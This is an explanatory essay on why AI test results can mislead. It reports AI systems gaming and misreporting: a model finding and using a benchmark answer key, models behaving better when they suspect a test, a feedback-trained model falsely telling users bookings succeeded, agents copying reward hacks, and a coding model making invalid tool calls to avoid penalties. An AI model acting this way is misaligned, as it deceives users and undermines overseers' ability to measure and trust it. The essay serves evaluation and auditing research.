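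A staged release reaches many more people. If a service with 50 million conversations a day gives a new model to 1% of its users, the model will have about 500,000 conversations a day. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations would occur about five times a day, and one that happens once in 10 million would occur about once in 20 days. Someone still has to notice these failures, and the first users may differ from later ones, especially if they are volunteers or approved customers.

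The people in these tests do not all have the same choice about taking part. Participants in the medical trial consented, and their illnesses were imaginary. People applying for welfare in Amsterdam needed the money and had nowhere else to apply. The council that represented welfare recipients had called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot. It argued that checking everyone in this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

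Because a staged release can harm people, the developer should decide beforehand what result will end it and who bears the burden of proof. Amsterdam required the team to show that the model did not discriminate, so an inconclusive result was enough to stop the pilot. If the city had required proof of discrimination, the same result would have allowed the pilot to continue.

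## When the system can tell that it is being tested

A hiring algorithm gives an applicant the same score whether an auditor or an employer runs it, so only the company that operates it could game the audit. A general-purpose AI model, however, may distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in the two, even if its developer honestly submits the model that the public will get.

### When the operator games the audit

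*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines its title as giving people the false impression that a model is fair. The paper studies explanations of automated systems, many of which are too complex to read. A company may therefore give an auditor a short list of rules that approximates the system's decisions, and it can pick a list that is much fairer than the system.

In one experiment, a model predicted which people in a US census sample earned more than $50,000 a year. The shares of men and women it labeled as high earners differed by 13 percentage points. The researchers found a rule list that agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points, so an auditor who read only the list would have seen less than half of the disparity. A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that such explanations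 can also fit decisions they were not built to explain, so a good match with new cases is weak evidence that an explanation is honest.

An operator can also give the auditor different answers from the ones ordinary users get, and changing a few may be enough to hide a disparity. If an auditor submits applications from 200 men and 200 women, each changed answer moves one group's selection rate by half a percentage point, so two changed answers can hide a gap of one point, as Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) show in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. They also describe a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its public ad library, repeated them and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches were then a poor measure of how many scam ads other people saw.

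One defense is to include questions whose true answers the auditor already knows. If the operator changes m of n answers and can't tell which k questions are checks, the chance that it changes at least one of the checks is about

1 − (1 − m/n)^k

With 20 checks among the 400 applications, the auditor has a 9.5% chance of catching an operator who changes two answers. An operator hiding a ten-point gap has to change 20, which raises the chance to 64%. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that the auditor has to keep what it expects the answers to be private, because an operator who knows this can always find answers that look both fair and honest. Godinot and colleagues would instead make the operator answer a much larger set of questions and use cryptography to conceal which ones count, so that hiding the same gap requires many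 more false answers.

The company may also change the system after the audit. Suppose a tool selects half of a group of 2,000 applicants, and an auditor tests a random 1,000 of them. The company could switch to a model that gives those 1,000 the same answers but rejects everyone else, which would cut the group's selection rate from 50% to about 25%. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) calls an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate would stay accurate for any model that gives the same answers to the audit's questions. To achieve this, an auditor needs to know what type of model the company uses and choose questions whose answers leave little room for the selection rate to change. That is feasible for a simple scoring formula, but a chatbot can behave in far too many ways for a set of questions to rule out most of them.

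All these defenses deal with a dishonest operator. They can't help if the operator is honest and the system itself responds to the test.

### How recognition biases a score

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or for signs that it suspects this. The term doesn't imply that the model is conscious. Evaluation awareness matters for measurement if the model behaves differently when there are signs of a test.

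Here is an invented example. A model breaks a rule in 2% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 80% of test tasks but only 1% of real ones. The two rates of rule-breaking are then

in the test: 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 10% = 3.6%

in use: 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 10% = 9.9%

The test understates the problem by a factor of almost three. A larger test of the same kind would only estimate the 3.6% more precisely.

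A model might also behave worse in a test than in real use, because there are signs that nothing real is at stake. Capability scores can be wrong too. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic ran its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. The model inferred from the style of the questions that it was probably facing a benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it.

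*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses the difference between recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it. Researchers measure each in its own way:

| Measure | Method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Ask the model whether a transcript comes from a test | Whether the model would consider this without being asked |
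| Stated suspicion | Search the model's reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test | Whether a model that makes no such remark has recognized the test |
| Change in behavior | Compare behavior on the same tasks with and without signs of a test | Which sign caused the change, if several differ |

### Recognizing a test when asked

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), from the research program LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, tests whether models can classify transcripts as evaluations or real use. It has 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, including chats and the work of coding agents. The researchers asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether a user or a grader would receive the output. A transcript's score is the share of answers that pointed to a test.

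The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models tested.

When models seem to tell tests from real use, they may partly be responding to which model wrote the transcript. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a real transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Every judge model rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A benchmark with real transcripts from a different mix of models could therefore rank the same judges differently.

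Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 openly available models and found a similar problem with format. On ordinary chat transcripts, 24 of the models were better than chance at telling tests from real use. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. When the researchers varied format and purpose independently, so that some real requests looked like exam questions and some test prompts looked like casual messages, the best score fell to 0.622. One version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, barely better than chance.

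So some models mostly recognize the format of an exam. If all of an evaluator's tests have that format, a model that reacts to it will still behave differently in use than in the tests. Evaluators could partly address this by varying the format or starting from real conversations, as OpenAI's deployment simulation does.

Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to recognize one unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

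### Suspicion that a model does not state

Many evaluators look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning. Such remarks are easy to find, but their absence is weak evidence that the model is unaware of the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that the AI Security Institute found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed any awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For the previous model, the figures were 72% and 11%. An evaluator who counted only remarks would have concluded that the problem was shrinking, even though the newer model recognized evaluations more often.

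Developers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark and 16% of cases in a test for destructive coding, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Even these signs don't show that the model behaved differently.

### Does behavior change?

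*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven robot tasks in which a person gives a harmless instruction but the scene contains a hazard. In one task, the robot has to prepare a solution from two bottles, one containing bleach and the other acid. The settings ranged from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm. Early versions of the tasks often made models suspect a test, so Alt put one or two ordinary tasks before each hazard.

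Where the models' reasoning was readable, Alt found suspicion of a test in 19% of hazardous episodes that called for a single answer and 6% of those with continuous control. For each of the three open-weight models, which anyone can download, episodes with such suspicion were unsafe less often than those without it. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of episodes with suspicion were unsafe, compared with 39% of the rest.

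The settings might explain part of this correlation. Suspicion was about three times as common in the single-answer settings as under continuous control, and the six models together were also safer there (21% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 43%). If the comparison pools all the settings, suspicious episodes would tend to look safer even if suspicion had no effect.

A model that suspects it is being tested can still act unsafely, because it may misjudge what the testers want. In one episode, DeepSeek's model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct response might be to refuse. It then guessed that the testers wanted it to mix the bleach and acid, and did so.

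Experiments can show whether signs of a test cause a model to behave differently by changing those signs and keeping the task the same. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests on average. When the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, they complied with 13.2%, so telling models that they are being tested can make them look safer than they are. But when the prompt said that the situation was real, compliance fell further, to 12.2%. Part of the drop may therefore come from adding any statement that makes the request seem more serious.

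The result can also depend on which behavior the researchers count. In another of their experiments, one small model clearly refused 16.5% of requests described as real, but only 10.7% of the same requests when they were described as hypothetical. Its compliance rate barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers.

Nayan and colleagues then compared six measures related to awareness across the models. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures had a statistically significant correlation. Models that were better at recognizing tests were less affected by the framing of harmful requests, with a correlation of −0.79. A high recognition score therefore does not prove that a model's safety results are inflated, at least among these models, which are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

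Other experiments also gave conflicting results on whether stating a suspicion of being tested changes a model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted statements of suspicion into the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on their benchmark behavior. Aranguri and Bloom found that stated suspicion caused one model, Kimi K2.5, to refuse more often on a safety benchmark.

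A model's response to signs that it is being tested may change from one version to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), reports an experiment with a task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts with the original prompt and 53% with an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line reduced cheating by its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, from 34% to 7%. The figures come from a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the results hold up, evidence that the older model ignored signs of a test doesn't show that the newer one will.

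### What the newest system card reports

Developers publish a new model's test results in a document called a system card. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the system card for Mythos 5.2. For its automated behavioral audits, Anthropic gave an AI investigator tools for reading the model's internal activity, and an AI judge then scored each transcript for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the judge saw a link between internal signs of awareness and a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and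 32% for Opus 5.

By this measure, awareness affected the model's behavior in more than two-fifths of the transcripts. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how it changed. Awareness might have made the model more honest, more cautious or simply more likely to mention the test. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, a reader can't tell whether the misbehavior rates elsewhere in the card are too low, or by how much.

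A model that recognized every test would still produce sound scores if it always behaved as it would in use. Evaluators therefore need to know how much a model's behavior differs between testing and use, which takes two measurements on similar tasks. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should behave the same in both settings and may say when it thinks it is being tested.

### Limiting the claim

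Vishwarupe and colleagues call this difference the evaluation differential:

ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is the rate of some behavior under test-like conditions, and P_D is the rate under conditions like those of real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test tasks, and the developer wants to claim that it will do so in no more than 10% of tasks in use. If other evidence suggests that ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is

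P_D = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

The test result seems to support the claim, but the claim is false. They therefore propose that evaluators limit what they say according to the kind of claim:

| Claim | What an evaluator can still say if behavior differs |
|---|---|
| The model is able to do something | The claim stands for the conditions of the test |
| The model does something at a certain rate in use | The test may limit the plausible range, but doesn't support a single figure |
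| The rate in use is below a safe limit | Nothing about use, if the difference is large enough to push the rate over the limit |
| Any of these, when nobody can estimate the difference | The claim is undetermined, and the report states what evidence would settle it |

To apply this, an auditor writes down the exact claim, runs the same tasks under test-like and use-like conditions, and removes possible signs of a test one at a time to see which matter. The auditor then reports the original claim beside the one the evidence supports. Vishwarupe and colleagues recognize that the audit depends heavily on who decides what counts as use-like. If the developer alone decides, the audit may only confirm what the developer already wanted to say.

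OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, trained models not to scheme. Covert misbehavior became rarer in tests, but the trained models also showed more awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert behavior increased when the researchers directly removed this awareness and decreased when they added it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the training reduced covert behavior under the test conditions, and that awareness accounts for at least part of the reduction. In their view, a developer could not claim from this evidence that scheming will be equally rare in use. Their conclusion seems right, and it is better than reporting only the lower rate.

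But the method can't show whether the model meets a safe limit. The published report didn't set one in a usable form, and a test still differs from real use even when the model is unaware of being tested. The 5% example avoids this difficulty by assuming that the 20-point difference is known. Anyone who knows the test rate and the difference already knows the rate in use, so the formula adds no information. The hard part is measuring behavior under conditions like those of real use.

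Deployment simulation can provide that measurement for common failures, but ordinary conversations rarely give a model a chance to sabotage a project or deceive its developer. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that some tasks exist only as tests and have no version resembling real use to compare them with. Claims about those tasks remain undetermined, so whether the developer may release the model depends on who has the burden of proof.

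## Harms that build up through feedback after release

A test can describe a system correctly on the day of its release, but the system can still become harmful through a feedback loop, in which its outputs change the data or behavior by which it is later shaped or judged. Fairness researchers worked out the mathematics of some simple loops in 2017 and 2018, and AI models now have feedback loops too.

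### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as an urn of colored balls. In a city with two districts and one patrol, each recorded incident is a ball, red for the first district and black for the second. Every morning the city draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the district of that color and puts the ball back. If the officers find an incident, the city adds another ball of the same color. The other district gets no new ball, even if crime occurs there.

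Say that a patrol finds an incident on 60% of its days in the first district and 50% of its days in the second. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, so the first district should get 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or 54.5% of them. If s is the share of patrols that go there, the district's share of new records is

0.6s / (0.6s + 0.5(1 − s))

When the city splits its patrols evenly, 54.5% of the records come from the first district, which is the correct share. But if the city then sends 54.5% of its patrols there, the district produces 59.0% of the next records. If the city matches its patrols to those records, the share rises to 63.3%. A city that always matched its patrols to its latest records would send 86% of them to the first district after ten rounds and 97% after twenty.

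Ensign and colleagues proved that the first district's share of the urn also goes to 100%, even when the two rates are as close as 10% and 11%. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes, but an urn that keeps every record drifts slowly. If it starts with ten balls of each color, a single patrol would need about 17,000 days to bring the first district's share to 75%, ignoring random variation. Real departments have many patrols, and their software may use only recent records, so the drift can be much faster.

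Simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California, divided patrols between the two districts with the most records. The top district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in the urn model it ended up with all of them. In simulations spanning 300 years, the predictions from the model behind PredPol, a commercial program, varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the correct shares.

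Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If residents' reports are accurate and count as much as the patrols' own discoveries, the share in the example settles at 56.8%, which is close to correct. However, real crime reports are noisy and vary by area.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the patrols' records. When a patrol finds an incident, the city keeps the record with a probability equal to the share of patrols that go to the other district. If 80% of patrols go to the first district, 100 days of patrols produce 48 records there and 10 in the second. The city keeps 20% of the 48 and 80% of the 10, or 9.6 and 8 on average, so the first district's share of the kept records is again 54.5%. In the simulations, this brought the urn and PredPol close to the correct shares, though PredPol's predictions stayed noisy.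 The correction assumes that patrols find incidents at the true rate. If officers look harder for crime in one district, the corrected records still overstate crime there.

An auditor who compared the uncorrected predictions with the recorded data would find nothing wrong. Once 90% of patrols go to the first district, 100 days produce 54 records there and 5 in the second. The first district then accounts for 92% of records, close to the 90% of incidents the software predicted. To find the fault, the auditor has to divide recorded incidents by patrols, which gives 0.6 (54/90) in the first district and 0.5 (5/10) in the second. This requires a log of where the patrols went, and it can't be done if all the patrols go to the first district, because there is then no rate to calculate for the second.

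### Equal lending rates and falling credit scores

Decisions can also change the people they concern. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a bank that lends according to credit scores. In their simulations, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. If p is the probability of repayment, a loan changes the borrower's score on average by

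75p − 150(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan profits only when p is above 80%.

Here is an invented group of 100 people. Twenty of them have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The bank lends to the safest borrowers first:

| Lending rule | Share of the group that gets a loan | Change in the group's average score |
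|---|---|---|
| Only profitable loans | 20% | +10.5 |
| Every loan that helps the borrower on average | 40% | +12.0 |
| The same rate as in a richer group | 80% | −3.0 |

Under the last rule the impact ratio is a perfect 1, but the group's average score falls. A fairness rule that raised lending from 20% to 40% would have helped the group. Liu and colleagues prove that equal lending rates, whether among all applicants or only among those who would repay, can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

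"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" also reports simulations on 301,536 real credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black people. When a default cost ten times what the bank earned, equal rates did not lower the average, because the bank was more cautious with everyone. An auditor would have calculated the same impact ratio in both cases.

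The changes in scores were simulated over a single round of loans, on the assumption that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. The result also depends on knowing how a loan affects a score. The method in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) instead estimates such effects from past decisions, so it needs records of what happened to people afterwards.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

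A bank never learns whether the people it refused a loan would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for the people a system selects. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system then come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

If a bank approves 500 of 1,000 loan applicants and 450 of them repay, the repayment rate among approved applicants is 90%. The rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 45% to 95%, because the bank can't observe whether the 500 people it rejected would have repaid. Similarly, a judge who detains a defendant can't observe whether that person would have returned to court. Amsterdam's welfare model had the same problem, since it learned only from people who had already been investigated.

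An auditor might estimate the missing outcomes for detained defendants from released defendants with similar records, but the judge may have noticed something in court that the records leave out. For this situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible answers. Getting a single answer requires further assumptions.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual statistical corrections assume everyone had some chance of being selected. A bank can make this true by approving a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it approves 50 and 35 repay, it has probably been turning away many reliable borrowers. But the 15 who default end up with more debt and lower credit scores, so the experiment harms some borrowers as well as the bank.

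### When approval becomes the training signal

A developer creates a loop much like the urn by training a model on users' ratings, releasing it, collecting ratings of the new version and training again. The training for the sycophantic GPT-4o update included thumbs-up ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already run such a loop with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

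The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other AI models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers retrained it on those ratings until the ratings stopped rising. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted approval for plans such as taking drugs or stealing, and the model learned to encourage them. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of retraining.

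In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from details in their background and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before the training.

Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Filtering out bad conversations with another model stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model instead talked users out of booking.

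This was a small model by current standards, in situations that the researchers had chosen because they expected trouble. Later work with real users found milder faults. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe an experiment at Meta in which they trained a larger Llama model partly to earn heart reactions, which users give to about one message in 1,000. They compared three versions in the company's chatbot, each on at least a million prompts:

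| Weight on heart reactions in training | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so the model, which was trained partly to earn hearts, learned to say goodbye. When hearts had the highest weight in training, it sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% at the lower weight. This happened even though the training also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

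Han and colleagues could accurately forecast approval before a release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, their predictor's scores on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in heart reactions. But the predictor was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones and sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, so a developer who relied on it alone could predict approval but not whether replies were true or refusals justified.

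Real users sometimes approve of replies that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe risk was to beliefs, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions. Training on such ratings could therefore reinforce the problem, though the study doesn't show that it has.

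Cursor, which makes programming software, can release a new version of its coding model every five hours, trained on how users responded to the last one, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. The company originally discarded training examples in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then never counted against it. Cursor had accidentally created a selective labels problem, which it fixed by counting invalid requests as failures.

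Rewards other than ratings can also have this effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded two small models only for changing a listener's beliefs. The models then used over 25% more misaligned strategies than before, and more than four times as many fabrications.

### Conversations that nobody checks

Developers learn about misbehavior from conversations that someone checks, usually because a user complained or an automated monitor flagged them. As in the urn model, misbehavior goes unrecorded where nobody looks.

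Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers find misbehavior in 2,000 of the flagged ones. The developer might report a rate of 0.2%. The reviewers then check a random 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations and find misbehavior in five. Each of those five stands for 990 conversations, so an estimated 4,950 unflagged conversations contain misbehavior, and the monitor has probably missed more than it caught. With only five cases, the true number of misses could be anywhere from about 1,600 to 11,500, but even the low end is large compared with 2,000.

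This weighting is closely related to the correction for patrols, which gives less weight to records from places that officers visit often. If the developer instead updates the monitor using only confirmed cases, the monitor will get better at finding the kinds of misbehavior it already finds, and other kinds will seem, from the reports, not to exist.

Who submits feedback also matters. Among the rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, potentially harmful ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They can't tell whether this happened because the model changed, people began to trust it more, or different people were submitting ratings.

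### Agents that copy a cheat

AI agents increasingly work in groups and read each other's work, which gives bad behavior another way to spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

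Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up traced most of this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once a cheat was in the file, what agents saw made a large difference:

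| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels, and they copied it far more often when it was labeled "accepted". Even so, catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading if other agents could still read it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty file). Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

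Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept that share to 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

The effect also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

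Agents can make a team less safe without copying anything. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both targets, so they had to choose between safety and savings. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even if the software treated 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients and no one else, the average cost would be $1,445.

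With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software written by teams of agents than for software written by single agents. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only about one point. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A developer who had tested only the news task would have had no warning of the gap on the sepsis task.

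The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the software, so they tested the whole less often, and when they noticed harm, they fixed it less often. Whether anyone tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it explained 84% of the gap, but much less of the gap on the news task.

Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help. Teams did about as well as single agents on the sepsis task when one agent had authority over safety and the manager wrote down the safety requirements first. The same arrangement worked for four of the five models on the news task. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

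### What a test before release can do

Evaluators can run a feedback loop before release by having simulated users rate a model, retraining it on the ratings and repeating the process for several rounds. After each round, they measure an outcome not used in training, such as whether a booking really exists. The 2024 experiments by Williams and colleagues show that a few rounds can reveal a dangerous incentive. They don't show that the simulation predicts how far or how fast a real product will drift. Simulated users can also be a poor substitute for real ones, as the simulated patients in the medical trial were. The forecasts of heart reactions did match real behavior, but only for the next release.

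The evidence is stronger for testing agents in groups, since both Vaid and Srinivasan and colleagues found large failures that a test of one agent would have missed. An evaluator can give some agents a shared file containing an accepted cheat, give others an empty file, and compare the two groups. Vaid mostly used 84 agents per condition, but far fewer would be enough to detect a difference as large as 4% versus 94%. However, the tasks were artificial, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in real teams of agents.

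Checking a random sample as well as the flagged cases has the firmest basis, because the statistics are the same as in any survey. Vaid had AI readers check every flagged submission and a random 10% of the rest. Before release, evaluators can do the same with simulated conversations to find out what their monitor misses. Checking random conversations reduces users' privacy somewhat, but it doesn't require giving anyone a risky loan. The method works only if reviewers can recognize the harm, and a small sample will miss very rare failures.

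Developers can also decide before release which quantities to watch, how often to measure them and what change would make them withdraw the model. Cursor's experience suggests that this helps. Its model learned to ask users questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The company's monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits, so the company changed the reward. This is a single success, reported by the company itself. A list of quantities also covers only the problems that someone has thought of. The researchers at Meta, for example, noticed the goodbyes by reading the model's replies, and few people would have thought to count them.

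## Deciding how long a test result holds

A correct test result can become wrong after release because of a feedback loop, but also because the developer changes the system or people start using it for something else. Someone has to decide when a result is no longer valid and what should prompt a new test.

### What a single test date leaves out

A model can do more harm even if nobody has changed it. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice in 0.1% of conversations about coding and 2% of conversations about personal problems. At release, 5% of its conversations are personal, so the overall rate is

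0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%

A year later, 20% are personal:

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 2% = 0.48%

The rate is now about two and a half times as high, but a developer who repeated the original test would get the same result. Similarly, before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI paid too little attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

People also find uses that nobody planned for. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, give the example of Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that users quickly manipulated into posting abuse. They argue that auditors should treat a property such as fairness as a limit and keep estimating the risk that the system in use is breaking it.

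Evaluators may also learn more about a model they have already tested. In August 2026, OpenAI thought that Astra, which it had not yet released, might reach "Critical", the company's highest level of cybersecurity capability. After more evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that it did. Better prompts and software can also improve an old model's performance, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single measurement of capability as a lower bound.

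### New York's one-year rule

New York City's law on hiring tools lets an employer use a tool only if it has had a bias audit within one year of that use, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Anyone can check the date of an audit, and a yearly audit can catch unreported changes, including changes in who applies.

The one-year period is weak because an audit still counts after the vendor changes the tool. Suppose an audit in January finds that a tool selects 50% of men and 42.5% of women, an impact ratio of 0.85. In late March, the vendor retrains the tool, and the women's rate drops to 35%. The ratio is now 0.70, but employers can cite the January audit for another nine months. If 1,000 women a month apply through the tool, over those nine months it will reject about 675 whom the audited version would have selected.

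A candidate could argue that the retrained tool is no longer the one the auditor tested. But the rule as DCWP states it doesn't specify how much a vendor can change a tool before it counts as new. And if the audit doesn't identify the version tested, an outsider can't tell whether the tool has changed since the audit.

### What can change under the same name

A general-purpose model has many more parts that can change after release, and most of them can change without a new name:

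| Part | What may happen | Why an old result may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the model further, for example on users' ratings | The model may learn to flatter |
| Compression | The developer stores the model's weights less precisely to save money, which is called quantization | Answers may change slightly, and rare ones may change more |
| System prompt | The developer edits the model's standing instructions | One sentence can change how often the model breaks a rule |
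| Memory | The model starts to use notes from earlier conversations | A test that began each conversation afresh left this out |
| Tools | The developer lets the model send email or run code | A bad answer can become a bad action |
| Connected software | A website or database that the model relies on changes | The model may receive false information or an attacker's instructions |
| Safeguards | The developer loosens or replaces a filter | Requests that the filter used to block now get an answer |

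In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou showed that this was already happening. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March of that year to 51% in June. Both versions are long out of date, but newer evidence suggests that unannounced changes are still common.

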